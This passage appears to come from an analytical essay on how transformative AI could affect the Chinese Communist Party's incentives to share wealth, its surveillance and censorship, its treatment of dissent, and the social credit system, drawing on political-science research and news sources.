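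Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil-rich autocracies may differ from other countries in ways that long predate the oil. For example, a state too weak to tax or to build industry may end up depending on oil because it has little else. They therefore followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as their resource income grew. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only after governments took control of it in the 1970s. Until then, they argued, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

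This dispute is about whether oil prevents democracy, and China is already undemocratic. Andersen and Ross's reply still matters for China because it suggests that the political effect of oil income depends on who controls it. The Party would almost certainly control the income from Chinese AI, whether through state ownership or its power over private companies.

Selectorate theory explains more directly why a ruler spends money on some people and not on others. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Every leader depends on a "winning coalition", the people whose support he needs, drawn from a larger "selectorate", the people who could in principle join it. A leader with 100 units to spend can give 10 units each to ten supporters, but if he needs ten million, private gifts would be worth almost nothing, and he does better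 to build hospitals and roads that everyone uses.

Formally, the Party's 100 million members are the selectorate. The coalition that keeps Xi in power is far smaller, though it still includes people who can run an army, a police force and thirty-odd provinces. AI that could do much of that work would shrink the coalition further. In a 2010 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments fearing revolution tended to provide more public goods if they relied on the population's work. Those with unearned income, such as oil money or foreign aid, tended to cut public goods, because these also help people organize.

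*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that governments and companies pay for schools, health care and decent wages largely because productive people make them rich and powerful. Once AI is more productive than people, that motive disappears, and the powerful will tend to invest in AI instead. Drago and Laine do not think this is inevitable, and they cite Norway, whose institutions were strong enough to share oil wealth widely. They want to spread AI so that ordinary people stay economically useful, and to strengthen democracy, which the Party rules out.

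In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is selfish. They argue that economies, states and cultures have mostly served human needs partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles one at a time, each institution has less reason to respond to people, and change in one speeds up change in the others.

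The Party's leaders could lose control as well. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) describes the drive for AI as a bet that human labour will fall in value, and expects authoritarian states to be as vulnerable as democracies to systems that no law can hold to account. He argues mainly by analogy with things like market crashes and pollution, which cross borders whatever a government wants. The Party watches for rival centres of power more closely than most governments do, so it might notice the problem sooner. But officials who relied on AI for their information might miss problems that the AI did not report.

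### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in the following example are hypothetical. The example assumes that a strike can force a ruler to concede no more than the cost of the strike or the cost of repressing it, whichever is smaller. If the strikers demand more, he represses the strike or waits for it to end, depending on which is cheaper.

In a simple example, the economy produces 100 units before automation, of which workers earn 55. A general strike would cost 27.5% of output and repression would cost 10%, so workers can force the ruler to give up at most 10 units. After automation, the economy produces 1,000 units. Machines do nearly all the work, so a strike would cost only 1% of output, or 10 units. Machines also do much of the repression, so it would cost only 0.5%, or 5 units. People can then force the ruler to give up at most 5 units.

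Paying the population the 55 units that workers used to earn would now take 5.5% of output instead of 55%. The ruler would have 945 units left, compared with the 45 that used to be left after workers were paid. People could not force him to pay more than 5 units, though he could easily afford far more than 55.

The table adds cases in which only one of the two costs falls as a share of output, or neither does.

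| Case | Output | Cost of a strike | Cost of repression | Most that people can force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 27.5 | 10 | 10 |
| After automation | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Strikes become cheap, repression still costs 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Repression becomes cheap, strikes still cost 27.5% | 1,000 | 275 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither share changes | 1,000 | 275 | 100 | 100 |

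Cheap repression alone reduces people's leverage to 5 units, even if the economy still depends heavily on their work. If strikes become harmless but repression stays expensive, people can still extract 10 units, but that is now 1% of output rather than 10%. Their leverage grows with the economy only if the ruler still needs their work and still finds it expensive to repress them.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that a revolt would threaten the leaders' lives as well as their output. A frightened ruler might pay far more than 5 units, as several have. The calculation also treats concessions as a single payment, but people would need the money every month. Anything above the forced amount would be a gift, which the ruler could reduce or attach conditions to. The recipients would have no threat comparable to a worker's threat to quit when wages fall.

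### Would the Party share the wealth?

The optimistic case is that the Party would share AI's wealth because its claim to rule rests heavily on having made ordinary people better off. Hoarding that wealth would discredit "common prosperity" among the officials and soldiers who have to believe in it, most of whom have relatives who would lose out. The commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* who expected the Party to share more equally also pointed to its control over China's capitalists.

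The Party has also been generous before when generosity cost it little. For most of its rule farmers paid an agricultural tax, which many hated, and rural protests grew through the 1990s. By the early 2000s industry had grown so much that the tax brought in only about 1% of state revenue, and the government abolished it in 2006.

The Party also responds to unrest. In November 2022, people in several cities protested against the zero-COVID lockdowns, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests were probably not the only reason, since the economy was suffering and the virus was already spreading out of control. But leaders who have seen crowds call for Xi to resign have a motive to keep people comfortable, and giving them money would be one of the easier ways to do it.

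The Party also has a newer reason to want people to spend. Its leaders now describe domestic demand as vital to economic security, according to China Daily's *Spurring consumption remains top priority in 5-year plan* (2026), presumably because foreign governments can shut out Chinese exports. Xinhua's *China targets 60-trln-yuan retail sales, consumption-driven growth during 2026-2030* (2026) reports that the cabinet has approved a plan to raise household consumption "significantly" as a share of GDP. But the plan's target for retail sales implies growth of about 3.7% a year, The Standard calculates, down from roughly 5% in the previous five years. Bloomberg's economists expect consumption to reach 46% of GDP by 2030, which would be progress but still far below the American share.

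The pessimistic case is that the Party can already afford to share more and mostly chooses not to. Tripling the average rural pension in 2023 would have cost about 920 billion yuan, or roughly 0.7% of GDP. The government does spend on consumers, but in ways that also help industry. Xinhua's *China ramps up consumption push as policy priorities set through 2030* (2026) lists 250 billion yuan for 2026 to subsidize people who trade in old goods for new ones, such as electric cars. The same money would have raised the pensions of the 173 million rural pensioners by about 120 yuan a month, which is more than half. According to a reply in the forum discussion, Xi has preferred in downturns to put money into strategic industries such as aerospace and nuclear power rather than into household spending.

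Defenders of the Party can fairly answer that money is tight, because local governments are deep in debt, the population is ageing, and pensions commit the state to decades of payments. Abundant wealth from AI would remove most of these worries.

The longer record gives some support to both sides. Household consumption fell from about half of GDP in the early 1980s to about 35% in 2010, then recovered to around 40%. In absolute terms, it grew many times over during the same decades. So while the Party still needed people's work, it let them become much better off even as their share of the economy shrank.

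Rivalry with other countries could keep the share low. AI and robots can build more AI and robots, or weapons, so the Party would always have another use for the output. If investment paid extremely high returns, leaders could always argue for postponing consumption a little longer. But on the illustrative figures, restoring everyone's old income would take only 5.5% of output, and even a leadership obsessed with power could invest most of the other 94.5%. A serious military race might tempt it to take the 5.5% as well, but this would add little to what it already had and could cause a great deal of anger.

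A Party-led China would probably share enough for most registered citizens to live better than they do today. There is less reason to expect that it would share much more than that, or that people would have any right to the money. The Party could also use the hukou register to decide who gets paid and how much, and a farmer's family might then again receive a fraction of what a family in Beijing gets.

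### Which oil states resemble China?

The Gulf monarchies offer a hopeful comparison. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are not democracies, but they give their citizens free health care, housing support and secure government jobs. Saudi Arabia, fearing the uprisings that spread through the Arab world in 2011, announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, wages and benefits. But Qatar can easily buy its citizens' loyalty because it has only a few hundred thousand of them, and the foreign workers who make up most of its population get very little of the wealth. China would need enormous income to pay 1.4 billion people on that scale, though transformative AI might provide it.

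Norway found its oil in 1969, when it already had a capable civil service and a long-established parliament. China has a capable civil service but no comparable parliament. Its administrative capacity makes it unlikely to follow Equatorial Guinea, where the president's family and its associates took much of the oil money while most people stayed poor. A government that could run the poverty campaign could distribute an income. But Chinese citizens, unlike Norwegians, could not vote out a government that spent the money on itself.

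Russia and Iran seem closer to China in the ways that matter most here. Both have large populations, powerful security services, a hostile relationship with the United States, and leaders who believe in a national mission. In 2010 Iran cut its fuel subsidies and began paying nearly everyone about $45 a month, one of the closest things to a universal income any country has tried, but the government let inflation destroy most of its value. Russia raised wages and pensions during the oil boom of the 2000s. In 2018 it raised the retirement age, though Vladimir Putin softened the change after public anger, and since 2022 it has spent heavily on its war in Ukraine. Neither government starved its people, but neither gave them a secure claim on the oil.

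Oil wealth is an imperfect guide to AI wealth. Oil prices sometimes collapse and force rulers to cut spending, while AI would produce many different goods and might give a steadier income. AI also needs chips, electricity and, at least at first, skilled engineers, who could bargain for much more than the average citizen. And every oil state has had human soldiers and police with relatives among the public, so a ruler who stopped the payments had to worry that his own forces might disobey him.

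## Surveillance, policing and the treatment of dissent

Like the rulers of oil states, the Party still relies on human soldiers and police. Its security services collect a great deal of data about Chinese citizens, but people have to do much of the work of investigating a suspicious message and imprisoning its sender. The effect of AI would depend largely on how much of that work it could take over.

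### From a train ticket to a police visit

In 1998 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, proposed a national surveillance system called the Golden Shield Project. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes how it works. By 2005 the first phase had given local police a database with residents' photographs, ID numbers, addresses and household members. ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices sent data to the system, and software searched websites and forums for sensitive keywords. From 2006 the police added street cameras, and later facial recognition. People in China need ID to buy a SIM card or open a social media account, so the police can usually connect a phone or a post to a name.

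A separate database lists people whom the police consider a potential threat to stability. Many are petitioners, people who take a complaint about a local official or a land seizure to a higher level of government. If a petitioner on the list books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the police in their home county, who send officers to stop them. In Xinjiang, a police platform also picks out new suspects from the data.

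Police often start with a warning, but they can also hold someone for up to 15 days without trial. In more serious cases, prosecutors can bring vague charges such as "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", which usually carries up to five years in prison, and subversion, which can carry a life sentence. Courts convict well over 99% of defendants.

AI is now used in most of these stages. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that gets much of its money from governments, described how China uses AI in censorship, policing, courts and prisons. In 2022 China's supreme court told judges that AI may assist them but must not decide cases.

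Such rules may have little effect in practice. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems that governments use to watch or police people in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They expected the features that help authoritarian control to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in varying combinations. One such feature was human oversight that failed because the people using the system did not follow the rules. A Chinese judge with hundreds of cases might also come to approve whatever the software recommends.

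### Where the system still needs people

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends more on labour and organization than on technology. He pieced together his evidence from local government yearbooks. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, he estimated that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people serve as general informants, mostly unpaid, not counting the specialized informants the police recruit. Between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population, are on the watchlists of two mass surveillance programmes.

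China monitors its population with about 2 million uniformed police. If it had as many secret police per person as East Germany did, it would need about 8.5 million of them. It needs far fewer because universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees do some of the watching. The Party can reward people who help and punish people who refuse, since it controls so many jobs and opportunities.

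In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), Pei says that only about 3% of the information from general informants concerns dissidents or banned groups such as the spiritual movement Falun Gong. The rest is about what is going on in society, which helps officials notice trouble early. According to a police gazette from Shaanxi province, about 10% of the police's own informants infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, about 40% watch places such as libraries and stations, and the rest report whatever they hear.

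The government has also divided neighbourhoods into grids of roughly 1,000 people. An attendant patrols each grid and uses a phone app to report problems with public safety, traffic, sanitation or social stability. Pei thinks the system looks perfect in theory, but that in practice governments have to pay the attendants and struggle to combine their reports.

Watching someone closely takes even more labour. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the legislature, local authorities may assign a team of five people to a single target. Doing this for everyone on the watchlists would take between 36 and 64 million people. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if another 1% of the population became a threat, perhaps during a long slump. Money is also a problem, because local governments pay about 85% of the cost of domestic security, and the cameras need constant cleaning and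 repair.

Transformative AI would ease most of these limits. Abundant wealth would pay for the cameras, and software could combine the grid reports and read far more messages than informants could overhear, though police or machines would still have to visit people's homes. Pei's evidence may understate how much technology already matters, since yearbooks probably contain more about meetings and recruits than about secret software. He says that outsiders know little about how the high-tech side of surveillance works.

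### Soldiers who refuse

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warn that AI may remove a ruler's dependence on people to carry out orders. This dependence limits a ruler mainly because some people will refuse to carry out cruel orders.

The best-known Chinese example of an officer refusing to act against protesters comes from 1989. That April, students gathered in Beijing to mourn Hu Yaobang, a reformist leader whom the Party had pushed out. Over the following weeks the gatherings grew into huge demonstrations against corruption and for political reform. In May the leadership decided to impose martial law, and superiors ordered Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, to send troops into the capital. He refused to lead them because he thought the protests were a political problem that the army should not settle. A military court later sentenced him to five years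 in prison, and the Party expelled him.

The 38th Group Army went into Beijing under another commander. On the night of 3 June 1989, its soldiers did some of the worst shooting, on the avenue west of Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead in the city range from a few hundred to several thousand. One general's refusal did not stop the massacre, because the Party could replace him.

An order can fail if enough people refuse to carry it out. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops failed to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup, partly because their officers were unwilling, and the coup collapsed. A ruler cannot know beforehand how many people will obey such an order, and this uncertainty probably deters some rulers from giving one. Obedient machines would remove that uncertainty. Xu Xu, the political scientist who studied the Golden Shield Project, argues that even ordinary digital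 surveillance may lower the risk of a military takeover because it reduces a dictator's reliance on the army.

Robots that could replace an army in a crowded city are further away than software that reads messages, and no country is known to have them. Rulers who used them would also face a new danger, since whoever controlled the software could turn the robots against them. The Party would presumably divide control among several people, as it does with its security agencies now, and some of them could still refuse orders. But a few technicians would be much easier to vet and watch than an army.

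AI will probably affect everyday enforcement first. Officers now ignore offences, warn a neighbour or don't bother to act, and none of this takes great courage. Software that logs every alert and response would make such leniency harder to hide.

### What two studies of police technology found

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with nearly 3 million government contracts. After unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government that usually covers a city and its surroundings), the police tended to buy more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies) went with an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations.

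It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy more AI where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether crowds gather. They identified weather conditions that tended to go with local unrest when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. These conditions had about a quarter less effect where the police had bought one standard deviation more AI, and about half the effect where they had bought both AI and cameras. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference.

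This is good evidence that the technology has some effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is large. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats in news reports. The main estimate of the reduction is also only borderline statistically significant. The economists do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

The paper's findings on staffing bear on Anthropic's argument. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. So the technology was already replacing some patrols, although people still had to analyse what it produced. Companies that won contracts to supply police with AI after unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses.

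Xu Xu studied whether surveillance of radicals changes how a government treats everyone else. Dictators can spend money on welfare, which wins over moderates, or arrest the radicals who would organize protests. Arrests are cheaper, but the government has to know who the radicals are. Surveillance makes them easier to identify, so Xu expected it to lead to more arrests and less welfare.

A study of about 2,860 Chinese counties and city districts found that those in areas that had finished the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005 went on to spend between 4% and 12% more on police, prosecutors and courts than others did. For the second phase, the study used a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. An average county had only 0.13 detentions a year, and the counties that received cameras early had about 0.1 more, nearly double the rate. Spending on welfare and agriculture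 grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance, and the shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security.

The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on welfare. Xu treats lower grain and cotton output in the counties with cameras as a sign that the government was doing less for farmers, but output could equally have been lower because towns were expanding onto farmland. By 2017 the gap in arrests had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but he cannot tell from his data which explanation is right.

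He also limits his theory to governments that do not rely on oil or similar income, because those governments have to choose between paying people and policing them. A Party whose wealth did not depend on labour could afford both. His findings therefore support a forecast of more precise arrests under AI, but they are weak evidence that welfare would fall.

### What censors leave alone

The Party has also been selective about which speech it censors. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones later disappeared. Posts that criticized the state and its leaders, even viciously, were no more likely to disappear than other posts. The censors concentrated on posts about events that might bring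 people together in the streets. For example, after the artist Ai Weiwei was arrested in April 2011, posts about him surged and so did censorship, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky disputed how tolerant the censors were, arguing in 2019 that much of the surviving criticism was about policies the government had asked the public to comment on. The posts also date from before Xi Jinping took power. Since then the police have detained people for mocking him, and the authorities have closed the accounts of many well-known critics. The finding that the censors worry most about crowds is probably more accurate today than the finding that they tolerate insults.

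Censorship took a great deal of labour. King and colleagues estimated in a 2013 talk that the government had about 200,000 censors and between 20,000 and 50,000 internet police, and that individual companies employed up to 1,000 censors of their own. Another 250,000 to 300,000 people wrote posts for the government. Language models can now do much of this work and can recognize sarcasm and coded phrases that keyword filters miss. Censors will tolerate less criticism if they previously left it up because they were too busy to remove it, but AI need not change much if they left it up because it was harmless or even useful.

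### The protests that still happen

In late November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that zero-COVID barriers had trapped the victims. Over the following weekend crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and students held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say. These were the most widespread political protests in China since 1989.

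Pei told Cheung that the protests surprised Beijing partly because they happened on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions, and copycat protests spread because nobody cracked down in the first 24 hours. The police later used phone data to find people who had been near the protests, questioned many of them and detained some for months.

The authorities didn't foresee the protests because the surveillance system tracks known threats, and most of the protesters had never been on a watchlist. AI might have detected the anger spreading online. The authorities were slow to respond because people in the government wait for orders. AI would have shortened that delay only if the leaders had allowed software or local police to act without waiting for orders.

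Smaller protests are common. The China Dissent Monitor, run by the American organization Freedom House, recorded 1,392 incidents in the third quarter of 2025, 45% more than a year earlier. Many involved workers owed wages or buyers of unfinished homes. The researchers depend on videos and reports that escape the censors, so part of the rise could come from better collection. Surveillance has not stopped people from protesting when they lose their wages or savings, but it has been better at keeping separate protests from joining into a movement.

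### The dictator's dilemma

Repression creates a problem for rulers that the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the "dictator's dilemma". The more people fear a ruler, the more they hide what they think, and the harder it is for him to tell who supports him. He may then spend too much on people who are already loyal and fail to see a revolt coming.

AI could help the party learn what people think without asking them, by analysing purchases, movements and private messages, which are harder to fake than cheers at a rally. People may also mind digital surveillance less than human spies, and so be less guarded under it. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, gave college students in two regions of China different information about surveillance and found that digital surveillance was less likely than surveillance by people to damage their trust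 in one another.

Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes people in China follow rules more carefully at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk. Surveillance would then deter people less, but their behaviour would reveal more about them. The police could restore the fear by punishing more people, but that would also make people more careful about what they reveal.

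Knowing who is angry also does not tell leaders what has gone wrong. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in an online group about a dangerous new illness. Within days the police identified him and made him sign a statement admitting he had spread false information. The surveillance worked as intended and helped suppress an early warning about COVID-19. Better AI would have found him faster. It could also have compared his message with hospital records and alerted Beijing, but only if the leaders wanted it to look for officials' mistakes as well as rumours.

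The leadership has reason to want this, because local officials hide bad news from it too. It already uses satellites and sensors to check their reports on pollution. AI would therefore probably solve much of the dilemma for individuals and some of it for policy. But in 2022 the leaders could have learned from their own data that people hated the lockdowns, and they changed course only under pressure from the economy, the virus and the crowds. If AI could prevent crowds from forming, the leaders might know about the public's anger and feel no need to respond.

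### A petitioner, a critic and an organizer

AI might help a woman whose county government has taken her land. Today local officials have a strong motive to stop her from taking her complaint to Beijing, because complaints damage their careers. If central government software checked every petition against land records, she might not need to travel, and a rich state could easily afford to compensate her. But if the county controlled the software, it could predict her trip before she bought a ticket, and taking a different route or borrowing a phone would not be enough to get through. The outcome would depend on whether Beijing wanted to hear complaints about its officials more than it wanted to avoid unrest.

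A man who complains online about hospital fees is probably safe now if he does not name Xi or call for a protest. AI could make him safer, because software that can distinguish a complaint from the start of a campaign would give the police less reason to punish him as a precaution. But AI could also make it easier to silence him without his noticing. A platform could hide his posts from other users, or fill the replies with bots that politely disagree with him. The police could also read his private messages and old posts, so a joke from ten years ago might count against him if the political line changed.

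The outlook is worst for people who try to organize. A worker who wants to connect strikers at three factories has to find people he can trust, agree on a date and keep it secret. Each step leaves traces that AI could put together, and some of the sympathetic strangers who contact him could be AIs working for the police. Officers might visit him before he had done anything illegal even under Chinese law, perhaps with a warning and an offer to pay the strikers' wages. The strikers could end up better off, but the police would still arrest him if he tried again.

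## What the social credit system is and what it shows

The social credit system is a collection of records and blacklists that Chinese courts and government agencies use to make people and companies obey the law. It is more likely to affect a man who doesn't repay a loan, or a company that sells tainted food, than a strike organizer, who mainly has to worry about the police. Horsley, in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, wrote that officials blacklisted people for specific and relatively serious offences, and that there was no system giving every citizen a score that rises and falls with their behaviour, as many people outside China think. Horsley was replying to Mike Pence, then the US vice-president, who in October 2018 called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

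Jeremy Daum, a Yale Law School researcher who translates Chinese laws, traces the mistake to early analysts in China Brief's *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations*. He thinks they confused the government's enforcement records with a propaganda campaign about honesty and with scores that private companies were testing. The best known of these scores was Sesame Credit, from the e-commerce company Alibaba, which gave perks to users who scored well. It was never the government's score for citizens, and the central bank eventually refused the company a credit licence.

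### Company records and industry blacklists

The system grew out of banking. In the early 1990s officials wanted a way to judge whether people and small firms could repay loans, especially in the countryside, where few had a borrowing history. Food scandals, fraud and breaches of labour law later persuaded the leadership that China had a wider problem with trust. In 2014 the State Council issued a planning outline for the years to 2020 that used "credit" to cover financial credit reports, records of whether people and companies obey the law, and efforts to teach the public to be honest. Officials have since developed these three mostly separately, and the legal records have become the core of the system.

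Most of those records are about companies. Each company has an identification number, and agencies file its permits, inspection results, fines and court judgments under that number. Regulators inspect companies with bad records more often. They also rate companies, but a good rating is weak evidence of good conduct in general. Vincent Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, notes that Alibaba had the highest possible score in its home province despite its monopolistic behaviour.

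Regulators blacklist the worst offenders in their industries, and other agencies have agreed to penalize those offenders too. Daum's *Untrustworthy* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) gives the example of a company blacklisted for selling tainted food, which could find it harder to get permission to trade securities. An agency usually has no power to punish someone who hasn't broken its own rules, so most of these penalties are measures such as stricter review of permit applications. In December 2020 the State Council told agencies to reserve blacklists for serious violations, such as endangering health or defying a court.

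The blacklists are short for a country of China's size. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the Berlin think tank MERICS, found that about 1.1% of companies nationwide were on a blacklist in 2019. In 28 model cities, the lists held just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to about 0.5% of the cities' population. Between 70% and 90% of the entries were for people who had not made court-ordered payments.

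### What happens to a debtor

Suppose a court orders a man to pay a former business partner the 300,000 yuan he owes. If he doesn't, the partner can ask the court to enforce the judgment, and the court orders the man to pay and to declare what he owns. Judges then look for his money themselves. *China courts step up enforcement, punish thousands for defying rulings* (Cao, 2026) reports that they work with more than ten agencies, including the police, the central bank and the aviation authority, and that in 2025 they added a single online platform for finding hidden assets.

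If he still hasn't paid, the court can restrict his spending, a power courts have had since 2010. He then can't buy a plane ticket or a seat on the fastest trains, though he can still take a slow train. He buys tickets with his ID number, so the sale fails. He also can't go on holiday, renovate his home or send his children to an expensive private school.

If the judges decide that he can pay but refuses, or that he has hidden his assets, they also put him on the list of judgment defaulters, which the courts started in 2013 and publish. The Supreme People's Court's annual report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), says that judges do not list debtors who have nothing to pay with, and that those willing and able to recover get a grace period. But the spending limits can apply to anyone with an unpaid judgment, so a man who is broke may stay off the list and still be barred from flying. In most of China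 he can't file for bankruptcy either. Shenzhen, one of the few places that allow it, recently cancelled the remaining debts of the first person to complete its process, after four years of supervision.

The simplest way to get off the list is to pay the debt, or to settle with the creditor and keep to the settlement. Under rules the court revised in 2017, judges should then delete the name within three working days. Otherwise a listing normally lasts two years, or longer for people who use violence or repeatedly evade payment. Debtors can also ask for a temporary exemption from the spending limits. One man got an exemption by claiming he needed medical treatment, then went abroad to gamble, and the authorities prosecuted him. In 2025, courts convicted 4,461 people of refusing to carry out a judgment.

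In 2025 Chinese courts added 2.34 million entries to their list of defaulting debtors and removed 2.67 million, according to Huanqiu's *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势* (2026). Removals had exceeded new entries for seven straight quarters. The number of people on the list fell for the first time in 2024, and by another 5.2% in 2025. Press reports in late 2023 put the total at about 8.5 million, so it is probably around 8 million now, or less than 1% of adults. The Supreme People's Court also says that pressure from the list has led 18.85 million debtors to pay since it began, though some would presumably have paid anyway.

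Mistakes and excessive punishments happen. Daum reports that some people were put on a list without the required notice, and that others struggled to get off one when they were entitled to. A court in Wuhan banned someone from leaving the country over a debt of 593.55 yuan (about $85). In a China Youth Daily survey, 83.9% of respondents feared being blacklisted without knowing it.

### The cities that did keep scores

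The idea of a citizen score has some basis in fact, since some cities tried it during the 2010s. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitions and online comments, Rongcheng for littering and jaywalking, and Suzhou planned to penalize people who cheated in online games.

Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied one of these systems in "Meritown", their name for a city of a million people that the government treats as a national model. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarizes their results. Under the city's 2019 rules, every adult started with 1,000 points, and 389 rules added or took away points. Those with the highest grade got benefits such as a discount on heating, and the police monitored those with the lowest. A person lost 50 points for abusing a family member and could earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering.

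Daum wrote in 2019 that people lost points in the local systems for breaking the law. In Meritown, established laws and regulations already covered 66% of the offences, but the city added about a third itself. Most of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. During the pandemic, officials quickly added rules, such as a 10-point deduction for not wearing a mask. Rural residents faced 28% of the penalties, compared with 12% for urban residents, and got 6% of the chances to earn rewards, compared with 48% for urban residents.

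In 2019 the central government told cities that they could not punish people for low scores and that only formal legal documents could justify a penalty. Brussee says that official media had criticized several of the schemes, usually for scores that illegally restricted people's rights or had nothing to do with credit. In 2021 Rongcheng made its system voluntary and limited it to rewards. The surviving schemes work much like airline loyalty programmes, and few people take part. About 15% of Hangzhou's residents had activated an account, compared with 5% of Xiamen's and 1.5% of Wuhu's.

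### Do people in China approve?

In 2018 Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users. About 80% approved of social credit systems and only 1% disapproved, and approval was highest among richer, better-educated and urban people. Most respondents knew the idea from commercial scores such as Sesame Credit, and few knew of any government scheme that included them. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, suggests that people who have lived with corruption and fraud welcome an attempt to raise standards. That is plausible, especially for people with money to lose to fraud.

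The 1% disapproval figure is harder to believe. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) tested how far people in China hide their political views in surveys. They gave people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Half the lists included an extra, sensitive statement about the Party, so the difference between the two averages showed what share of people agreed with it without anyone revealing their own answer. More than 90% supported the Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did when asked this way. Social credit is a less dangerous subject than the Party, so people probably hid their views less in Kostka's survey.

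Censorship also affects what people know about social credit before anyone asks their opinion of it. In a study of 750 college students in three Chinese regions, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao (2022) told some of them that the system could be used for repression, which significantly lowered their support. Telling students that it helped keep order did not raise support. Much of the approval may be sincere, but it depends partly on the government's control of what people hear about the system.

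### The rules since 2022

China still has no social credit law. The government published a draft in November 2022, and the law firm CMS reported no further news of it by about the end of 2025. In the meantime the Party and the cabinet have issued policy documents, including joint guidelines in March 2025 with 23 measures for a system with unified rules that covers every type of organization and individual. The guidelines also extend industry blacklists in property, internet services, recruitment and energy, and bar seriously dishonest companies from receiving government funds or tax incentives and from issuing securities, according to Interesse in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*.

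Other recent changes make it easier to recover from a bad record. New rules on how companies can have negative records removed took effect on 1 April 2026, according to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*. The People's Bank of China's *中国人民银行关于实施一次性信用修复政策有关安排的通知* (2025) set out a separate, one-off measure for personal bank credit. Lenders would no longer see records of missed payments of up to 10,000 yuan from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid them by the end of March 2026, and borrowers did not have to apply.

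The central bank said it wanted to help people recover from the pandemic and to support the economy. People with bad credit records borrow and spend less, and the Party currently needs consumers to spend. If the Party's income came mainly from AI, it would have less economic reason to forgive people with bad records. It would also have less reason to pursue them over small debts, so it isn't clear whether it would treat them more leniently or more harshly.

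### Which limits would AI remove?

Social credit is the least digitized of China's big monitoring projects, according to MERICS. Only 10% to 25% of the records on various industry blacklists reached the central databases. Officials in some model cities kept records in Excel and published them as images. Even the model cities produced only one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. AI could fix most of this quite soon, because it can read tables in images and match names across badly kept files.

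Some of the disorder also arises because agencies don't like sharing their data. The central government has been telling them to share it for over a decade, and better software won't change their motives. But they can do it when the leadership cares enough. In early 2020, Chinese regions introduced COVID-19 health codes that did not work with one another, and officials and technology companies quickly learned to combine them. The courts have also begun testing a single national network that can bring together all of a person's cases.

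The most important limits on the system were political choices. The central government stopped cities from punishing low scores. It kept the technology companies, which hold the richest data on behaviour, out of the official system because it feared side effects and a public backlash. Since 2021 the law on administrative penalties has called for people to review evidence collected by machines. The Party also exempted its own organizations from the system. AI would not remove these limits, but it would make them easier to abandon because combining everyone's data would take few resources.

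Brussee doubts that the leadership will return to the idea of a score for everyone. He argues that most people behave well, that the police have better tools for those the Party worries about, and that a score covering everything would be too opaque to be useful. I find his argument about the score convincing, but it only mildly reassures me about the Party's control over people.

With good enough AI, an official could get a summary of everything in a person's file in seconds, so he would not need a score.

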